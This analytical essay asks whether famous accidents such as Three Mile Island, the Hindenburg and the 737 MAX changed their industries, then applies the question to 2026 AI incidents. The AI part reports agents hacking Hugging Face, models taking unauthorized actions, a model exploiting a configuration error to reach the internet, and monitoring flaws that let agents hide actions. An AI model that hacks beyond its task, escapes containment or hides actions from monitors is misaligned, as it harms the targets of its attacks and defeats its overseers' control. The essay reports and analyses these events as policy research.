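Csereklyei measured the nuclear capacity under construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and found a worldwide effect from Chernobyl but none from Three Mile Island. She notes that construction starts worldwide had already begun to fall in 1977. Her findings and Fuhrmann's could both be right if Three Mile Island discouraged countries that had no reactors while those with large programmes carried on. Fuhrmann did find a stronger effect in democracies and in countries that had not already invested in nuclear power. But both studies have to separate the effect of the accident from the effects of the second oil shock and the jump in interest rates, which came at almost the same time.

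The 72% figure is therefore poor evidence that one accident stopped the industry. Other estimates have the same weakness. *how we did not learn to stop worrying and love nuclear power* calculates that more nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths by replacing fossil fuels, starting from a goal of 1,000 American plants by 2000. Well before the accident, power companies had stopped placing the orders that this goal required.

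The accident may have had a larger effect on the industry's chance of recovery. No new reactor construction began in the United States for about thirty years. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* points out that when companies build fewer plants, fewer workers know how to build them, and their mistakes cause expensive delays. This is Arthur's mechanism in reverse, since building fewer plants makes the next one less attractive. This effect could have kept the industry small even after interest rates fell and fear faded, whatever caused the original decline.

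France used the same kind of reactor, but its nuclear programme continued after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. AI Impacts' *nuclear power* attributes the programme to the 1973 oil crisis and notes that the government announced it without a public or parliamentary debate. People who feared accidents had fewer ways to influence the decision there than in the United States, where private companies needed permits and loans for each plant.

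### The Hindenburg

The German airship Hindenburg caught fire while landing at Lakehurst, New Jersey, on 6 May 1937. Thirty-five of the 97 people on board died, as did a member of the ground crew. Newsreel cameras filmed the fire, and a radio reporter's distressed account became famous. People often say the disaster ended the age of the airship.

The Hindenburg disaster in 1937 ended passenger airship service almost immediately. The Zeppelin company withdrew its other airliner, the Graf Zeppelin, and never sold tickets for the new ship it was building. But most countries had already given up on large airships. Britain abandoned them after the R101 crashed in 1930 and killed 48 people. The US Navy lost the Akron in 1933, with 73 deaths, and the Macon in 1935. By 1937, only Germany was still carrying passengers across oceans by airship.

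Aeroplanes were also catching up. Pan American began carrying passengers across the Pacific by flying boat in October 1936, seven months before the fire. In the summer of 1937, Pan American and Britain's Imperial Airways made survey flights across the North Atlantic, and Pan American opened a passenger service there in 1939. A flying boat crossed in about a day, while the Hindenburg usually took two to three.

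The best argument for the Hindenburg disaster's importance is that it happened before aeroplanes had taken over the Atlantic. Without it, Zeppelin might have run a profitable service for a few more years and built better airships. The company had designed the Hindenburg for helium, which doesn't burn, but used hydrogen because the United States controlled nearly all the helium and restricted exports. After the fire, the US government considered selling helium to Zeppelin, but refused in 1938 after Germany annexed Austria. The war would have stopped the service in 1939 anyway, and by 1945 airlines could buy large, fast aeroplanes that military contracts had helped to develop.

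The fire therefore probably hastened an end that was already likely. It also provides little evidence about coordination breakdowns, because investigators never established what ignited the hydrogen.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners killed 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

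MCAS existed because of earlier design choices. The original 737 of the 1960s sat low to the ground, which made it easy to load but left little room under the wings. When Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, it had to mount them further forward and higher, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal part of the tail. A new aircraft would not have needed this, but airlines wanted one that their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training.

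The people who designed, approved and flew the aircraft had different information:

| Group | Information they had | Information they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's engineers | MCAS used one sensor at a time, and the final version could move the tail much further than the first | A realistic test of how pilots would react with several alarms sounding |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) staff who set pilot training | A description of an early version that worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres | Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds |
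| Lion Air's pilots | A general procedure for a tail that moves without a command | The existence of MCAS |
| Ethiopian Airlines' pilots | Emergency instructions issued after the first crash | A clear warning that they might be unable to move the tail by hand at high speed |

Boeing had a warning that pilots might respond more slowly than its safety analysis assumed. The analysis assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within four seconds, but congressional investigators found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds and had judged the result catastrophic.

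The Lion Air accident also involved a failed handoff between crews. The night before, another crew had the same problem on the same aircraft. They switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. Their entry in the aircraft's log left out this solution and the stall warning that had continued throughout the flight, so the next crew started with incomplete information.

In January 2021, Boeing admitted to federal prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training staff about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them in 2022, and the other never faced charges. If the deception was deliberate, the FAA's lack of information was not a coordination breakdown, for the same reason as in Cruise's dealings with its regulators. Whoever was to blame, the first crash happened partly because the flight crew did not know about MCAS.

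#### Grounding and return

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody changed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying with new instructions for pilots while Boeing worked on a fix. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, other countries followed, and the FAA grounded it two days after China did.

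The US grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, activates only once for each high reading and never overpowers the pilot. The FAA required simulator training, which Boeing had designed the aircraft to avoid. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over the company employees who do checks on its behalf.

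After the accidents, airlines cancelled hundreds of orders for the 737, but they have since placed thousands of new ones. They had few alternatives, because Airbus, the only other large manufacturer of such aircraft, had a waiting list of several years, and airlines that already flew the 737 would have had to retrain pilots and mechanics. The increasing returns that had tied Boeing to an old design also kept airlines buying it.

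Despite the new oversight, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Factory workers had opened the panel and closed it without reinstalling four bolts, and nobody inspected the work because nobody had recorded it. The FAA then limited how many 737s Boeing could build each month. That limit probably affected the company more directly than the 2020 law, because it reduced sales until Boeing improved its factories.

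### When an accident redirects a technology

A comparison of the three cases suggests that buyers' alternatives matter more than the number of deaths:

| Case | The technology before the accident | Buyers' alternatives | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | US orders had almost stopped | Coal, or no new plant | Stricter rules, less public support and probably a harder recovery |
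| Hindenburg | Most countries had abandoned large airships | Ocean liners, and soon aeroplanes | An earlier end to passenger service |
| 737 MAX | Airlines had thousands on order | Airbus, after a wait of years | New software, training and oversight |

The Boeing 737 MAX returned to service after two crashes that killed 346 people, whereas the American nuclear industry shrank after Three Mile Island, an accident not known to have killed anyone. An accident seems more likely to change the course of a technology if customers can easily do without it, and if they were already losing interest.

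An accident's effect on a technology also depends on whether engineers can fix the fault without giving up the technology. Boeing could rewrite the 737 MAX's MCAS software and keep the aircraft. Zeppelin could not stop using hydrogen without American helium. After Three Mile Island, the NRC could require a better indicator light, but that could not restore the trust of the many people who now doubted the industry's assurances that a meltdown would not happen.

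Timing also matters in Arthur's model, and the first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, shows this better than the other three cases. The Comet entered service in 1952, but metal fatigue destroyed two in flight in early 1954, and the fleet was grounded. A redesigned Comet returned in 1958, in the same month that Boeing's 707 began carrying passengers. Airlines kept buying jets, but mostly from Boeing. The accidents came early enough to affect which company led the market, although the 707 was also larger and faster and might have won anyway.

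These five conditions are only hypotheses: alternatives for buyers, falling demand, a fault that engineers can isolate, early timing and an organised opposition. If each is either present or absent, there are 32 combinations, and four accidents can cover at most four of them. Someone who started from the same cases could also have picked different conditions and explained the outcomes equally well.

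Famous accidents are a biased sample because people remember the ones that seemed to change something. Three Mile Island is rated level five on the seven-level international scale for nuclear accidents. A 1969 accident at Lucens in Switzerland has the same rating, but few people outside the industry have heard of it. Csereklyei also found no worldwide effect on construction from that accident. A 1957 explosion of nuclear waste at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union was more serious, at level six, but it happened at a military site and received very little coverage.

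A better test would start with a list of serious accidents in several industries, including forgotten ones. Researchers would record each technology's sales and alternatives in the years before the accident, predict which accidents should have had a lasting effect, and only then check the outcomes. They would still have to estimate what would have happened without the accident, and studies of Three Mile Island disagree on that point.

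## What AI incidents have changed so far

After an accident, companies and governments often announce changes they had already planned. To judge whether an AI incident caused a change, it helps to know when the change came, what reason people gave for it and what was already under way. The record is longest for self-driving cars, where enough time has passed to see which companies stayed in business.

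### Self-driving cars

One of Uber's self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018, and the crash plainly caused the changes that followed. Uber immediately took its self-driving cars off public roads. Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing in the state about a week later, and Uber closed its Arizona programme in May. In December it resumed testing in Pittsburgh at low speeds, with two operators in each car instead of one.

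It is much less clear that the crash made Uber give up on developing self-driving cars. In April 2019, Toyota and other investors agreed to invest $1 billion in Uber's self-driving unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion. Uber sold the unit to its rival Aurora in December 2020, after the pandemic had cut demand for rides and while Uber was trying to become profitable. Lyft sold its own self-driving unit a few months later, and Ford and Volkswagen closed theirs, Argo AI, in 2022. Neither of those units had been through anything like the Tempe crash. High costs and distant profits are enough to explain all three exits.

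California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The department said the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise then stopped its driverless service across the country, lost its chief executive and cut about a quarter of its staff. In August, the department had asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet after a collision with a fire engine. But the service was still expanding then, because another state regulator had just allowed Cruise to charge for rides at all hours.

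General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It cited the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition. The accident had contributed to that competition, since Waymo carried paying passengers in San Francisco over the following year while Cruise had no driverless service there. General Motors might have stopped the funding even without the accident, but probably later.

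Waymo kept growing under the same regulators. California let it expand to Los Angeles in March 2024, and its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week that May to more than 250,000 a week in April 2025. Its cars worked much like Cruise's, with laser sensors, detailed maps and remote staff. The incidents therefore had a large effect on which firms survived but only a slight one on what they built. Cruise's Origin, a vehicle without a steering wheel, did disappear, but Amazon's subsidiary Zoox has since put a similar one on the road.

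The Cruise case still gives some support to the claim that incidents can change an industry. Its employees' failure to give regulators the full facts may have hurt the company as much as the car's behavior did. But Cruise later admitted to filing a false report, so the omission may not have been a coordination breakdown.

### Amazon's review rules

In March 2026, after further outages, Amazon tightened its review of changes that engineers make with AI. Approval by a second person was already the usual practice, and Amazon had reinforced it after Kiro's December outage, so the company was applying an existing rule to AI-assisted changes. The outages probably explain the timing, but the rule affects how quickly engineers can use AI agents more than what kind of agents anyone builds. If Amazon kept the rule after engineers complained about delays, that would be stronger evidence of a lasting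 change.

### Pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic responded most directly to the incidents of summer 2026. It stopped its cybersecurity tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure in July, before it had found its own models' intrusions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company also paused its riskier environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, for several weeks.

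Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that most of that training had resumed by 31 August, although some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review. News reports on the post differ about the pause in tests run by outside firms. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic was lifting it, while Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* says that the post gave no date for lifting it.

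Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security work. Gizmodo notes that the move began in early April, around the time the company decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because of the model's hacking ability, though ITPro presents the move among the changes that followed the incidents. By June, Anthropic had called for a global pause in AI development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The July discoveries can explain why Anthropic halted particular tests, but its wider interest in security and in slowing AI development predates them.

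OpenAI's August pause is harder to attribute to a single cause. On 18 August, the company disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two separate reasons: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy.

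OpenAI representatives gave different impressions on the same day of whether the Hugging Face attack had prompted the new safeguards. The company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* quotes Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, as saying that everything the company was doing was "intended to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again". Both could be right if the attack determined which safeguards OpenAI needed and Astra determined when it had to stop. Fortune points out that OpenAI's policy already committed it to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level, so some pause might have happened without the attack.

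OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. It paused again in late September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that this pause ended on 1 October. By then, OpenAI had barred internet access, had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. On 28 September, it also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did badly in safety tests.

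The training pauses were short, but the new security rules could have a longer effect. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. Unlike a two-week pause, this cost applies to every later job. Monitoring may also not provide full protection, because part of it relies on reading a model's written reasoning. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* notes that this reasoning may not reveal a model's plan to break a rule.

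Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but by late October they had not verified the repairs. When the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported on OpenAI's August pause, it quoted commenters who suggested that laboratories could use safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. The public record does not show that OpenAI did this, but outsiders do not have enough information to rule it out.

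The companies' statements about how fast to develop AI changed over the same months. In mid-August, Anthropic argued that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for industry-wide safety standards but said OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", as ANI's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the whole industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up, and Altman agreed.

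*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the attack on Hugging Face had started a broader shift in how the laboratories thought about scaling safely. The claim is believable, but the source is anonymous, and the models' growing abilities gave people at the laboratories another reason to change their minds.

### Which rules are binding

The US government began to intervene before the July attack. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) traces the shift to April, when Mythos alarmed national security officials. In early June, President Trump ordered federal agencies to strengthen their networks and invited companies to submit models for testing 30 days before release. Later that week, his administration temporarily imposed export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon found a way around one model's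 safeguards. OpenAI also said the government had asked it to hold back the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that later attacked Hugging Face.

By early December, most of the measures that bound AI companies were older than the incidents:

| Measure | Legal force | Older than the July disclosures? |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose AI models | Binding since August 2025 | Yes |
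| California's frontier AI law | Binding since January 2026 | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Yes |
| Trump's June order | Directs federal agencies, voluntary for companies | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | A bill in Congress, not law | Yes, introduced in June |
| White House accord, 29 September | Voluntary | No |
| Subpoenas from the Federal Trade Commission, mid-October | Binding on the companies that receive them | No, but the inquiry reportedly is |

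California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has narrower rules on internal reporting and whistleblowers.

Six technology executives signed the accord with Trump a few days after OpenAI's second pause, so it looks like a consequence of the incidents. It calls for internal and external auditors but is voluntary (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). According to Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, its rules resemble what the companies were already doing. If so, the incidents led to a signing ceremony but little change in the companies' behaviour.

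#### An inquiry that came first

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Walker reports that the inquiry began before 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack probably did not prompt it. The agency told CBS News that it had opened the inquiry "this summer" (*FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). If both accounts are right, the inquiry started between June and 21 July.

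Even if the inquiry began with another concern, the incidents could still have affected what the agency asked for. Its October subpoenas request documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency has not explained why it started the inquiry.

Lawsuits are easier to connect with particular events. On 29 September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The day before, Florida's attorney general had asked a court for an injunction against the company, citing an Axios report on tens of thousands of potential security incidents. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight other state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October for alleged consumer protection violations. None of these cases has yet produced a rule for other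 companies.

#### Congress and the voters

Congress was also working on AI bills before the incidents. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in June, would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees had approved 11 AI bills by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor. A Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Overriding state laws could leave some companies with fewer binding rules than they have now.

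Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes two developments that respond more directly to incidents. One Democrat is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting, and a new cross-party group of House members plans to assess the causes of AI malfunctions. AP reported that, as of 4 December, lawmakers had not agreed on the core of any final legislation.

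The election result is poor evidence of the incidents' effect. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which usually draw complaints about electricity, water and land.

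Opposition to data centres had grown well before the summer. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* reports that developers cancelled a record number of them in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance. It also cites a spring poll in which over 70% of Americans thought that AI was advancing too quickly. In another poll in September, after the attack on Hugging Face, 64% said that AI was developing "too fast". The polls used different samples and wording, so they don't show that concern fell, but they also don't support the idea that the incidents turned the public against AI. The incidents may have made people who were already worried care more about the issue, but neither poll question measured that.

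### Waiting for a Hindenburg

In February 2026, Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at the University of Oxford, warned that the race to sell AI had raised the risk of a Hindenburg-style disaster that would destroy global confidence in the technology. He said the risk came from commercial pressure on companies to release tools before fully understanding what the tools could do and how they might fail.

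flyingpenguin's *The Hindenburg of AI Crashes Every Day, and Nobody Cares* replies that the disasters are already happening, but one at a time. Its examples include insurance algorithms that deny claims, crashes of Tesla cars, invented evidence in police reports and chatbots that encourage self-harm. Victims sue separately and companies settle quietly, so there is never one film that everybody has seen. Waiting for such an event, on this view, is an excuse for ignoring the harm.

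The reply is right that harm can be large without ever becoming a single event, which weakens Wooldridge's comparison. But it gives no evidence for its claim that powerful institutions work to keep the cases separate. Ordinary differences would have the same effect, because a denied insurance claim and a car crash involve different technology, victims and laws.

Wooldridge's comparison to the Hindenburg also fits poorly because most countries had already abandoned airships when the disaster hastened their end. AI companies in 2026 had growing sales, and few of their customers had an equally good substitute. A terrible accident could still lead to strict rules or end one company, but the airship's history is a weak reason to expect it to end AI.

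Some security experts had long expected that only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would make governments act. The attack on Hugging Face partly tested that expectation, since it was a single, dramatic event with a well-known company on each side. A week later, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the attack's implications. But nobody had died and there was nothing to film, so Wooldridge could fairly say that it was not the disaster he meant.

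Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge suggested a view between these two. He told Kahn and Forlini that the attack might not lead to regulation by itself, but that it had come only months after Mythos and that US regulators had now had several such shocks. The order of events in 2026 fits a series of shocks better than a single turning point. If several events were needed together, it is also harder to attribute regulation to them, because no single event was enough to cause it.

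### Whether the label decides the remedy

The day after OpenAI's disclosure, experts used different labels for the same attack. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, called it a loss of control and said society doesn't know how to build such agents fully safely. Jake Williams, a security researcher at IANS, suspected a "control failure" in OpenAI's laboratory and asked why any company would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again. Hobbhahn's label suggests changing the models or limiting what companies build, while Williams's suggests better test environments and outside audits.

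People may also choose the label that suits a remedy they already favour. An executive at the network security company Versa recommended security controls outside the model. The founder of Trua, which verifies people's identities, recommended better online credentials. Hugging Face's chief executive, whose company hosts open models, argued for open models without restrictions. Each recommended something close to his own business, though all of them may be right.

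The "rogue AI" label doesn't reliably indicate what a bill in Congress would do. The Stop Rogue AI Act, one of the bills that Crowell & Moring describe, would have a federal agency write security standards for organisations that use AI agents. Those standards would be just as useful after a human mistake. The AI Kill Switch Act fits the idea of a rogue system better, since it would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. Two other bills would make developers and operators liable when agents hack someone, whether the system went rogue or a person made a mistake.

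The label could matter more in court. Some headlines in July said that OpenAI's technology had acted "on its own". Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking is a crime only if somebody does it knowingly. If the agents chose the target themselves, it is hard to identify a person who knowingly hacked it. The group suing OpenAI tries to avoid this problem by accusing the company of knowingly using an unfair business practice. The question then becomes who chose to run the tests that way, rather than who chose to attack Hugging Face.

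Anthropic broadened its remedies as it broadened its diagnosis. In July it called for sealed test environments and clearer agreements with outside testers. By 31 August, when it was also blaming its models' behaviour, it planned to change the models as well. This is the best sign that a diagnosis can affect what a company fixes, although Anthropic had also learned more about the incidents in between. Researchers could separate the effect of the diagnosis from that of the evidence by giving officials the same account of an incident under two headlines, one blaming the AI and the other blaming the staff, and comparing the rules they propose.
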